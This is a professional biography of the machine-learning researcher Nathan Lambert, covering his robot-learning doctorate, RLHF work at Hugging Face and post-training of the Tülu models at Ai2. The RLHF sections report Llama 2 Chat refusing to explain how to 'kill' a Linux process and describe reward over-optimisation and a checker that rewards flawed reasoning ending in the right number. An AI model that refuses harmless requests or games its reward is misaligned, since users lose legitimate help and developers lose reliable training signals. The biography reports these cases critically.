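# Nathan Lambert: a professional biography

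## Career in outline, and doctoral research on robot learning at Berkeley (2017–2022)

Nathan Lambert is an American machine-learning researcher and the Executive Director of Trillium Labs, a nonprofit for open research on post-training that he co-founded and announced in October 2026. He began a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2017 and finished it in 2022. In May 2022 he joined Hugging Face, a company whose website and software many researchers use to share models. In October 2023 he moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, where he led post-training for the Olmo language models until he left at the start of June 2026. Most of these dates come from *Farewell Ai2*, a post in Interconnects, the newsletter Lambert founded and writes. Some profiles of him are out of date. The heading of his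 AI Engineer conference speaker page still gives his Ai2 position, and his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as the founder of an unnamed "stealth AI lab".

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. A language model assigns probabilities to text and produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Post-training is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text, and is meant to make it follow instructions, reason and behave as its developers want. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe, which is roughly what Lambert (2026) calls "open source" in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard. Of these concepts, only reinforcement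 learning mattered much to Lambert's work at Berkeley, where he applied it to real and simulated robots.

### From microelectronics to machine learning

Lambert studied electrical and computer engineering at Cornell University, concentrating on the mathematics of linear systems and on microelectronics. In *My path into AI*, published on Interconnects, he also mentions high-energy physics, lasers and a battery engineering internship at Tesla. Berkeley admitted him to work on microelectromechanical systems (MEMS), machines with moving parts built at the scale of microchips. Once there, he decided he should work on AI and asked Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, two of the university's leading professors of robot learning, to advise him, but both declined.

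He worked with Kristofer Pister in the Berkeley Autonomous Microsystems Lab. His first publication was a 2018 paper with Daniel Drew, Craig Schindler and Pister on the ionocraft, a flying microrobot that has no moving parts and gets its thrust from an electric field acting on air.

Roberto Calandra supervised Lambert's AI research. Lambert remembers getting "a break" when one of Levine's postdocs, whom he doesn't name, took him on "in 2018 or 2019". This is consistent with the career dates in TU Dresden's *Prof. Roberto Calandra*. Calandra was a postdoctoral scholar at Berkeley from 2016 to 2018, then a research scientist at Facebook AI Research (later Meta AI) from 2018 to 2023, and has been a professor in Dresden since March 2023. Lambert's first paper with him went online in January 2019, so the two were almost certainly working together in 2018, the year Calandra changed jobs. For most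 of the doctorate, Lambert's machine-learning supervisor therefore worked for a company. Levine, who had declined to advise Lambert, also co-authored that first paper.

Lambert also did internships at Facebook AI and DeepMind. MATS gives no dates for them, but his page in the dblp computer-science bibliography, *Nathan Lambert 0001*, contains some hints. A 2019 paper on teaching robots to walk has Tianyu Li as first author and Calandra, Franziska Meier and Akshara Rai among the others. A January 2022 paper on offline RL, which learns from a fixed store of past data, has Markus Wulfmeier and Martin Riedmiller of DeepMind among its authors and probably came out of the internship there. Lambert calls the whole path "a bumpy road", on which he had to fight for funding and for the chance to publish an AI paper at all. His department gave him its Demetri Angelakos altruism award for his efforts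 to improve the norms of its community.

### Learning to hover

Lambert's main subject at Berkeley was model-based reinforcement learning. In this method, a system first learns a dynamics model, which predicts a robot's next state from its current state and action, and then uses the predictions to choose actions. The method appeals to roboticists because real trials are slow and break things. With a good enough dynamics model, a robot can compare the predicted results of thousands of possible actions before it carries one out.

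In *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Lambert, Drew and colleagues tried this on the Crazyflie, a 27-gram open-source helicopter with four rotors. An aircraft that small tips over quickly, and its built-in controller corrects its attitude 500 times a second. The team bypassed that controller and sent power settings by radio from a computer on the ground directly to the four motors. They gave the learning program no simulator, human demonstrations or equations of flight.

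Learning began with random motor commands, which produced 394 usable data points at 50 readings a second, or about eight seconds of flight. The team trained a neural network on this data as the dynamics model. Nine numbers describe the craft's state at any instant: three angles of orientation, three linear accelerations and three angular accelerations. Four more give the motor settings, which are the action. A motor needs about 25 milliseconds to reach a new speed and the controller acts every 20, so the network takes the last four pairs of state and action rather than only the latest, which makes 4 × (9 + 4) = 52 inputs. The team tried histories of one to ten steps, and four gave the lowest test error. The network returns a mean and a variance for each predicted quantity, and the variance measures the prediction's uncertainty.

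Every 20 milliseconds, the controller draws 5,000 random candidate actions, each a set of four motor settings near those that keep the craft in the air. It runs each candidate through the dynamics model for 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds, holding the settings constant. It then gives each simulated flight a penalty that grows with the squares of roll and pitch (how far the craft leans sideways or forwards) and of the speeds at which the craft's angles change. It sends the action with the lowest penalty to the motors and starts again with the next reading. After every ten flights, the team retrained the network on the enlarged data set.

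Flights lasted more than two seconds by the third round under learned control, and the longest lasted about six. By the end, the 50 Hz model had 9,655 training points from just over three minutes of flight. A 25 Hz version took longer to learn, but the two controllers flew about equally well when trained on the same amount of data.

Good flights usually ended because the robot drifted. It had no measurement of its position or velocity, and the cost function measured only how level and steady the flight was, so a craft could score well while sliding sideways until it hit a wall. The hardware was partly responsible, since the Crazyflie also drifts into failure on a similar time scale under its standard controller unless it receives external corrections. Lambert and colleagues also report that a hand-tuned PID controller (the standard feedback formula in engineering) could not hover the craft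 at all at 50 Hz. That comparison somewhat favors the learned controller, because PID normally runs ten times faster on this robot and needs only a tiny onboard chip, whereas the learned controller needed a powerful graphics processor on the ground.

Crashes also made learning harder, because a collision could shift the motor settings needed for hovering by more than 10 per cent and so change the dynamics the model was learning. The team abandoned a promising series at 75 Hz after repeated collisions. They call their method "not yet an alternative to traditional controllers such as PID". They claim only the first use of model-based RL to hover a quadrotor with just onboard sensors, direct motor signals and no prior knowledge of its dynamics, and six seconds of hovering supports little more than that.

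The paper also notes in passing that "a lower model loss does not guarantee improved flight time". A network that predicted the Crazyflie's motion more accurately did not necessarily keep it in the air longer. The drone's flights varied so much that it was hard to find out why, so Lambert studied the question in simulation.

### Objective mismatch

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the problem. Lambert wrote the paper with Brandon Amos, Omry Yadan and Calandra, all at Facebook AI Research. Objective mismatch arises when a model trained to do well on one measure does not do well on the measure that matters. In model-based RL, the two measures belong to separate optimisations. Training looks for the model parameters θ that maximise the log-likelihood, Σ log p(s′ | s, a; θ), which is high when the model gave high probability to the next states s′ that followed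 each state s and action a. This formula does not include reward, but control looks for the actions that maximise the expected sum of rewards, Σ r(s, a), as predicted by the trained model.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot has to cross a floor of 100 tiles and leave by a doorway with 5 centimetres to spare on either side. Model A mispredicts the robot's position by 1 centimetre on 99 tiles and by 10 centimetres on the tile in the doorway. Model B is wrong by 3 centimetres on every tile. The mean squared error is 1.99 for A and 9 for B, so ordinary training favours A. But a robot using A would hit the door frame because the error there exceeds the 5-centimetre clearance, while one using B would get through.

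Lambert and colleagues trace the practice of training models for overall accuracy to system identification, the branch of control engineering that fits models of machines from data. Engineers in that field collect a very large amount of data covering everything the machine might do, fit one model that is accurate everywhere, and use it for any task. Model-based RL uses the same training objective without the conditions that justified it, because it is meant to avoid collecting so much data, and the data it does collect clusters around the paths the robot takes towards its goal.

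The experiments used two standard simulated tasks, cartpole, in which a cart moves to balance a pole, and half-cheetah, in which a two-legged figure runs. The authors trained 1,000 dynamics models for cartpole and 2,400 for half-cheetah with an existing algorithm called PETS, and compared each model's log-likelihood with the reward its controller earned. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when they measured it on data from expert performances, but they found no clear trend on data spread over the whole range of possible states.

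They also trained cartpole models and tested the controller after each pass over the data. Reward peaked and then fell, while prediction error on held-out data was still slowly improving after 500 passes. Stopping at the lowest prediction error, which is common practice, would therefore have produced a worse controller than stopping earlier.

Lambert and his co-authors also altered a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood, which was the training measure. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Two models can therefore score equally well in training and perform very differently in use. The experiment does not show how often normal training produces such a model, because the search was designed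 to find one. The comparison of thousands of normally trained models is better evidence on that question.

As a first remedy, Lambert and colleagues proposed weighting prediction errors by their distance from the best path through the task. Errors on the path count fully, and those farther away count less, with a weight proportional to e^(−d), where d is the distance to the nearest point of an expert run. In the invented example, if the robot's route crosses ten tiles including the doorway, counting only those tiles reverses the ranking, with a mean squared error of 10.9 for A and 9 for B. On cartpole, the method helped when training data were scarce but made results more variable with larger data sets. Training only on data from very close to the ideal path also hurt performance, because a controller that strayed slightly had no reliable predictions to bring it back. A more basic problem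 is that the method requires knowing the best path beforehand, which would leave the robot little to learn. Lambert and colleagues acknowledged that this would make the approach impractical. They considered weighting by reward instead, but rejected it because it would favour states near the goal and neglect those leading to it.

The paper's diagnosis of objective mismatch has held up better than its proposed solution. The training-curve experiment covered only cartpole because it needed so much computation, and the paper left other algorithms for later work. Still, its central point is now commonly taught. Stanford's course notes *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* warn that low one-step prediction error is not enough, and give the example of a video model that looks right but misses the small contacts that decide whether a robot grasps an object. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch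 in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Wei, Lambert and colleagues, classified the solutions proposed since then and still described how best to learn the model as unresolved. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds that the mismatch is often tolerable when a robot has a single fixed task, but becomes critical when its surroundings change. Lambert applied the idea to language models in a 2023 paper with Calandra on learning from human feedback.

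### The dissertation and the question of credit

The title of Lambert's dissertation, *Synergy of Prediction and Control in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, refers to the same relation between a model's accuracy and its use. Two further papers, *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (first posted in December 2020) and *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (March 2022), concern predictions over longer spans. Such predictions were already a difficulty for the Crazyflie controller, which predicts 12 steps ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. The twelfth prediction therefore depends on the previous eleven, and small errors can lead the forecast to states that no real robot would reach.

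Lambert is first author of both papers, of the Crazyflie and objective mismatch papers, and of a 2021 article with his three ionocraft co-authors that applied model-based RL to steering a flying robot. In this field the first author has usually done the largest share of the work and the last has supervised it. He was also the corresponding author for the Crazyflie paper, and the team put its code and flight videos online so others could check the result. This record is fairly good evidence that, as a doctoral student, he could repeatedly take a project through to publication.

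It is weaker evidence about where the ideas came from. The experiments in the objective mismatch paper used PETS, an algorithm that Calandra and Levine had published with two colleagues in 2018, and three of the paper's four authors worked at Facebook. Neither that paper nor the Crazyflie one specifies what each author contributed, and neither shows whether the student or the adviser first saw that prediction error was the wrong target.

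On other projects he contributed as part of a team. MBRL-Lib, a modular software library for model-based RL released in April 2021, has Luis Pineda as first author, followed by Amos, Amy Zhang, Lambert and Calandra. Lambert is also fourth of eight authors on a 2021 study of how much tuning training settings matters in model-based RL.

### Reward Reports

At Berkeley, Lambert also did separate research on how learning systems affect the people around them. His regular collaborators were Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who moved to a postdoctoral position at Cornell Tech; Sarah Dean, a doctoral student in the same Berkeley department; and Tom Zick, an AI ethics researcher who was also studying law at Harvard and later co-founded Trillium Labs with Lambert. They began publishing together in 2020, at first listing their names alphabetically, so the order does not indicate who did what.

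Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues made their main proposal in two 2022 papers. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* came out in February and addressed public policy. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, the technical version, followed in April, with Aaron Snoswell as an additional author. Gilbert is the first author of both. On the policy paper, dblp lists Lambert last of four, although the paper's own author biographies put him second. On the technical paper, he moved from third in the April preprint to second in the version published in 2023.

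A Reward Report is a document in which the designers of a deployed system keep an up-to-date record of what it optimises, why they chose that target, and what they assumed in choosing it. The choice of target can matter more than the quality of the model. Navigation software with the same traffic predictions suggests different routes depending on whether it minimises travel time or fuel. A feed that promotes posts likely to get "likes" has different effects from one that promotes posts likely to get long comments.

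Developers already had model cards, short standard descriptions of a trained model, and could in principle issue a new one with every update. Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why this would not be enough. The effects of a deployed system change over time, and one update can undo the benefits of another. Model cards also leave out why the designers chose a particular learning method and what evidence would change their minds. And people use many models through a fixed interface, so they may not notice when the underlying model changes.

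The paper includes sample reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project. These show that the form can be completed for quite different systems. The paper does not test whether keeping such reports would lead a company to make better decisions.

The 2023 version of the paper also describes a language model in terms of reinforcement learning. The conversation so far is the state, the model's reply is the action, and the user's response moves the conversation to its next state. Signals such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down serve as the reward. By then Lambert was at Hugging Face, which the paper lists as his affiliation.

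## Hugging Face and the move to language models (2022–2023)

Lambert left Berkeley wanting an industry research job with good pay and intellectual freedom, and he remembers Hugging Face as the only one that fit. He joined in May 2022 and, in his words on Interconnects, "wasted my time at the company until ChatGPT was released". Hugging Face did not hire him to lead work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of post-training in which human comparisons of answers supply the reward, though short biographies can give that impression. The hosts of the Latent Space podcast introduced him as the person who "bootstrapped the RLHF team", and MATS credits him with having "helped build" one.

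In those first months he worked on reinforcement learning and on Diffusers, the company's software library for image-generating models. dblp also lists him as third of ten authors on *Measuring Data*, a December 2022 paper with Margaret Mitchell as first author. He was producing work in this period, so "wasted" probably refers to a lack of direction.

### The explainer

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nine days later, Hugging Face published *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a blog post by Lambert, Louis Castricato, Leandro von Werra and Alex Havrilla that explained the method behind ChatGPT. The post went viral. Hugging Face followed it with a public lecture on 13 December and decided that Lambert should form a team to build on its success. In March 2023, he gave a talk subtitled "Pathways to Open Reproduction of ChatGPT".

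The post is good evidence that Lambert could explain a difficult method quickly to a very large audience, but not that he helped invent it. Its reading list goes back to a 2008 system in which people scored a learning program's actions, and it credits the language-model version to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, recorded in early 2024, Lambert said that Castricato, who had worked on RLHF at the open-source group CarperAI, supplied most of the information in the post, even though people had come to treat Lambert as the face of the subject.

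### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers often train it further on well-written example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Lambert and his co-authors treat this step as optional, but they want a starting model that responds well to varied instructions.

The model then writes answers to a set of prompts, and people compare the answers. They don't score each answer directly because one person's 7 may be another's 5, which makes the scores too noisy to train on. The post puts the usual quantity at about 50,000 labelled comparisons, which was still more than most university laboratories could pay for.

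A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a single score. The standard way to connect scores with comparisons is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the reward model scores A at 2.5 and B at 1.5, the gap is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the prediction. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. In this example the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice shifts the scores more.

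In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an RL algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm in 2022 was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far any one update can move the model. The reward also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

reward = r − λ × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for each word or piece of a word have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In an invented example with λ = 0.1, a sensible answer with a reward of 2 and a divergence of 5 gets a final score of 1.5. Gibberish that the reward model mistakenly scores at 4, with a divergence of 40, gets 0, though it would outscore the sensible answer without the penalty.

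RLHF is now only one part of post-training. In his Quito lecture, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) presented it alongside RL in which a program checks whether an answer is correct.

### TRL and StackLLaMA

When the explainer came out, the only large public set of comparisons for a general language model came from Anthropic. Lambert and three colleagues at Hugging Face found a cheaper source in Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers. Their data set has more than 10 million question-answer pairs with vote counts. Other researchers used it to train models in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025), which credits the data set to Lambert, Lewis Tunstall, Nazneen Rajani and Tristan Thrush.

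The data went into StackLLaMA, an April 2023 guide to training Meta's LLaMA model with the full RLHF process. The team paired better-rated answers with worse ones and kept at most ten pairs per question, according to Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* gives the training recipe. The team trained the reward model on 100,000 pairs and tested it on another 50,000. Memory was the main obstacle for anyone outside a large company. Ordinary training needs about 10 bytes per parameter, or 70 gigabytes for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, plus working memory, and the best graphics processors then had 80 gigabytes. The team therefore left the original parameters unchanged and trained small added layers.

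Author lists for StackLLaMA differ. One model card on Hugging Face lists Lambert last of seven authors in its citation, but first of the card's six writers. Another version cites Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023), *StackLLaMa*, with five names that don't include Lambert's. His best-documented contributions are therefore the data set and the documentation, and none of the lists shows how much of the training code he wrote.

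The guide used TRL, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning. The library's citation lists Lambert sixth of nine authors (von Werra, Belkada and colleagues, 2020, *TRL*). He did not start the library, which dates from two years before he joined the company. When version 1.0 came out in 2026, Hugging Face counted 3 million downloads a month and more than 130,000 public models trained with TRL. Lambert had left more than two years earlier, so those figures are a poor measure of his work.

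### DPO and Zephyr

In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons with no separate reward model and no RL loop. They showed that the best possible model under the penalised reward above already contains that reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, an answer's reward equals

β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

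where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β plays the same role as λ. The prompt term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains goes straight into the pairwise formula, and ordinary training can then raise the probability of the answer people preferred relative to the one they rejected.

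With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73 per cent preference, requires the ratio between the two answers' probabilities to grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Slight changes to each token's probability are enough to achieve this, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) used DPO with β = 0.1 to turn Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, into a chat assistant. The team began with supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5. The first model capitalised words wrongly and prefaced advice on washing a car with "I don't have personal experiences", so they corrected the data and filtered it down to about 200,000 dialogues. For comparisons they used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated four answers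 to each of 64,000 prompts. They treated the top-rated answer as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. The project involved no human labelling, and a training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

Zephyr-7B scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. This was the best result for a 7-billion-parameter model in October 2023. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times larger and trained with extensive human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-4 scored 8.99, and Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models in mathematics and coding.

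The paper's most useful experiment tested the two stages separately and together. With a single pass of each, fine-tuning alone scored 6.64, DPO alone 4.76, and the combination 7.00. DPO clearly helped, but only when the model could already hold a conversation. The comparison with Llama is less reliable, because GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and marked the test. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own output. They also left safety out of the work.

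Tunstall and Beeching share first authorship of the paper, and Lambert is third of its fourteen authors. His position suggests he contributed substantially, but the paper includes no breakdown of who did what. Within a month, he was also a co-author of Tülu 2, which applied DPO to a much larger model at Ai2.

### Objective mismatch in language models

Two papers from the same autumn took up themes from Lambert's doctorate. The first, *Entangled Preferences*, went online in October 2023, the month he started at Ai2, and the second followed at the beginning of November. The revised versions of both list him at Ai2, though he had probably done some of the thinking while still at Hugging Face. Both also print the reward model's loss with a sign reversed, so minimising it as written would train the model to prefer the rejected answer. The StackLLaMA code has the correct sign.

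Lambert and Calandra (2023) argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that RLHF can have the same objective mismatch they had found in robot learning, where a robot's dynamics model could predict better while its controller performed worse. In RLHF, the mismatch can arise between the reward model, the language model that learns from it, and the tests developers use to judge the result. Developers train the reward model to agree with recorded comparisons and the language model to earn a high score, then hope that both improve what users get. Lambert and Calandra object that nobody has shown these measures to be correlated.

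They have some evidence for their doubts. Reward models typically agreed with only 60 to 75 per cent of the human comparisons held back for testing. Llama 2 Chat refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a program, apparently because its training had rewarded refusing questions that sounded violent. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had shown in 2022 that training a language model too hard to maximise a reward model's score eventually makes its answers worse.

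The problem is in one respect harder than in robotics, where researchers can check a learned model against a simulated robot's true reward. In RLHF, they can check it only against more human opinions and imperfect tests. DPO partly helps because it merges the reward model and the language model, but developers still have to choose the comparisons and the tests. Lambert and Calandra recommend testing reward models directly for consistency and resistance to trick inputs, and borrowing methods from robot learning that account for a model's uncertainty.

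The paper contains no experiments, and its strongest claim, that RLHF will not fulfil its potential until researchers solve the mismatch, goes beyond the evidence. It acknowledges that the existing objective worked well enough to produce ChatGPT. Its contribution was to describe several known failures as one problem and propose a research agenda.

### Entangled preferences

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), previously titled *Entangled Preferences*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick ask whether a single score can represent what people want. They distinguish three ideas that RLHF conflates. Costs come from control engineering, where a goal such as using the least energy has a definite best solution. Rewards come from the study of animal behaviour. Preferences come from philosophy and economics, where scholars still dispute whether preferences can be measured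 or added up across people, but RLHF optimises them with tools designed for costs.

A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern allows preferences to be placed on a numerical scale, but only for one agent whose choices are consistent. RLHF pools the preferences of many people, whose views may also shift as they label hundreds of examples. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers prefer a blunt answer and 40 a gentle one. The pairwise formula fits this with a score gap of 0.41 in favour of bluntness. RL then pushes the model towards blunt answers for everyone, even though neither group was mistaken.

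Lambert and colleagues conclude from this history that reward models should be tested directly. Outsiders could already attack a commercial chatbot and publish what they found, but companies kept their reward models private, so outsiders could not examine the part of the system that encoded the values. Lambert and colleagues want developers to test reward models by category, such as reasoning or factual accuracy, compare their scores for harmful and neutral text, and tell users which preferences a model is meant to follow. They also recommend the Reward Reports that Lambert, Gilbert and Zick had proposed at Berkeley. The paper mostly raises questions and offers no measurements of its own, but its call for direct tests was specific enough for Lambert to act on at Ai2.

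### Hawaii

The event that led to his change of job had come earlier, in July 2023, when Lambert gave a tutorial on RLHF in Hawaii at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. The invitation showed how widely he had become known as a teacher of the subject in eight months, though he had not yet published a paper on language models as first author.

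By then he had burned out on working remotely across a large time difference. He had still enjoyed learning about language models and built a first community of readers and collaborators. At the conference he met Luca Soldaini, a researcher at Ai2, who told him the institute was hiring. Lambert saw a chance to do open post-training work at a much higher level. He recalls the interviews as "far from a sure thing" and thinks Ai2 hired him largely for his enthusiasm about RL projects that its researchers found attractive but were unlikely to start themselves.

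## Post-training at the Allen Institute for AI (2023–2026)

Lambert started at Ai2 as a research scientist and worked remotely for a while. He later described himself at that point as "just about a nobody". For most of his first year, he helped with models that other people led. According to MATS, he later became Senior Research Scientist and post-training lead.

The first was Tülu 2, part of Ai2's Tülu series of open post-training recipes. It came out in November 2023 with Hamish Ivison as first author. On Interconnects, Lambert calls it the first public model to use DPO well at 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of Zephyr. He describes his part as coaching Ai2 on how to release models well. He had a similarly small part in the first OLMo, the fully open language model that Ai2's pretraining team released in February 2024. He says he "squeaked onto the papers" by being helpful and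 doing some basic post-training.

### RewardBench

His own main project in those months was *RewardBench* (2024), his attempt to test reward models directly, as he had twice called for researchers to do in 2023. Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores both answers without access to these labels, and passes if it gives the chosen one the higher score. Scoring at random would give a baseline pass rate of 50 per cent.

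The items cover chat, reasoning and safety. A reasoning item might pair a working program with a buggy one, while a safety item might pair a refusal with a helpful reply to a question that only sounds dangerous. The test can also be used to score models trained with DPO, using the reward implicit in their probabilities. The reward models tested differed in how readily they favoured refusals, and many were weak at reasoning and at judging whether an answer had followed its instructions. These differences had been hard to see when developers judged reward models mainly by the chatbots trained with them.

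However, Lambert's own team wrote later in 2024 that strong results on reward-model benchmarks do not necessarily carry over to RL training. This is another case of objective mismatch, between a benchmark and the training it was supposed to inform.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow that gap with *RewardBench 2*. Most of its prompts are new and written by people, whereas most benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers run on finished models. Most items now have three rejected answers instead of one, which lowers the chance score to 25 per cent. Ai2 (2025) described the new version as substantially harder and said its scores correlate more closely with results in RLHF and in picking the best of several answers.

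Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first version. Some of the drop probably comes from the format. A reward model that beats any single wrong answer 90 per cent of the time would beat three at once only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³) if its mistakes were independent. The correlation with later performance is therefore the more important result. Saumya Malik is the paper's first author and Lambert is the last of seven, which suggests that he had moved from doing such projects to supervising them.

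### The Tülu 3 recipe

In the summer of 2024 Lambert began recruiting colleagues for what he called a "big frontier post-training project". Meta had released its Llama 3.1 models as a base model, which only predicts text, and an "Instruct" version, which Meta had post-trained. The plan was to post-train the base model and outperform Meta's Instruct version. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published the result that November in *Tülu 3*, with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. A 405-billion-parameter version followed in January 2025.

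The team began by collecting prompts. They surveyed public data sets, reviewed them by hand and kept those with clear licences. They excluded ShareGPT, a popular collection of chatbot conversations, because the people who posted the conversations had never agreed to their use in training. To fill gaps, the team had GPT-4o write new problems from the viewpoint of about 250,000 invented personas, which kept the problems varied. They also removed prompts that overlapped with their tests, after finding overlaps in several widely used data sets.

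Supervised fine-tuning used about 939,000 of these prompts with example answers. The team then left out one kind of data at a time to see what it contributed. Without the mathematics data, the 8B model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 31.5 to 23.5. Without the persona data, its score for following precise instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, fell from 72.8 to 53.6.

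The team then trained the models with DPO. For each prompt, they collected answers from their own fine-tuned model and from other models, and used GPT-4o to judge which were better. Because the model's own answers were included, the comparisons covered mistakes it actually made. The smaller models were trained on mixes drawn from about 354,000 of these comparisons. The team used a variant of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so that length alone doesn't skew the comparison. In an early trial, this variant raised the average score from 55.7 to 57.3, while the best settings they tried for ordinary DPO and for PPO gave no improvement. A later PPO run nearly matched DPO but took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one.

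The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct and gives the reward accordingly. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the expected value of

v(x, y) − β × KL

where v is 10 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The second term is the same penalty for drifting from the starting model that RLHF uses. A checking program has simply replaced the reward model.

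The team's training data included GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In an invented problem of this kind, a baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 29, and the model has to work out how many are left. It writes that 6 × 8 = 48 and 48 − 29 = 19, and ends with "19". The program extracts the last number in the answer, compares it with the stored solution and awards 10 points because they match. If the divergence is 4 and β is 0.05, the value used for the 8B model, the penalty is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and the final reward is 9.8. With the same divergence, an answer that ends with 21 gets −0.2.

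The program checks only the last number. A model that reached the correct answer, 19, by faulty reasoning would receive the full reward, while one that wrote "19 of the 48 rolls" would receive none, even though its answer was correct, because the last number is 48.

The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half mathematics problems and half instructions that a program could check. The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the programmed check, and the results became noisier. Even with the programmed check alone, the average score across all tests usually fell when a model moved far from its starting point.

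RLVR added little to the average scores of the 8B and 70B models. It raised the 8B model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6 and its MATH score from 42.0 to 43.7, but the model's overall average rose only from 64.7 to 65.1. The 70B model's average stayed at 76.2. Most of the improvement over the fine-tuned models had come from DPO. The clearest gain from RLVR was in the 405B model, whose MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3 in 75 training steps and was still rising when the team ran out of computing time.

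### Did it beat Meta?

The team split its tests into two groups. It used the development tests to make decisions about the recipe and did not look at the held-out tests until the models were finished. A different model had the highest average score, out of 100, in each group.

| Tests and model size | Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Development, 8B | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| Development, 70B | 76.2 | 74.1 |
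| Development, 405B | 80.7 | 79.0 |
| Held-out, 8B | 34.2 | 36.4 |
| Held-out, 70B | 47.2 | 51.3 |

(The 405B row uses a slightly different set of tests, so its scores are comparable only with each other.)

At 70B, Tülu 3's lead on the development tests also came from only two of them. It was 11.8 points ahead on safety and 16.4 ahead on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. Meta's version was ahead by an average of about 0.3 points on the other ten tests. AlpacaEval may have favoured Tülu 3, since another GPT-4 model had supplied the preferences used to train it.

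On the held-out tests, Meta's models beat Tülu 3 on six of seven at both sizes, losing only on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Tülu 3 had learned to write answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, which caused errors in the program marking one of the mathematics tests. Another test used one of Meta's Llama models as its judge. No one outside Meta knows whether the company used some of these tests during development. These problems could explain part of the gap, but they probably don't account for all twelve of Tülu 3's losses in fourteen comparisons.

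According to the paper's summary, Tülu 3 also surpasses Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. This is true at the larger size, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.5, above Tülu 3's 65.1. A fair reading is that a nonprofit nearly matched Meta's post-training with a recipe anyone could copy, and beat it on the tests the team had been working towards. No developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, had released that model's post-training data at the time, so the published recipe was probably more useful to other researchers than the scores.

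### The name and the idea

Lambert and his colleagues coined the term RLVR, but the idea of rewarding a language model for answers that a program can check is older. They call the method "novel" but also describe it as a simplified form of earlier techniques, including 2022 work in which models learned from their own successful reasoning. Other researchers had already used RL with checked answers to improve mathematics alone, and had rewarded models for writing code that ran correctly. In Tülu 3, Lambert and his colleagues extended the approach to several skills, made it one stage of training a general-purpose assistant, and published the data and code.

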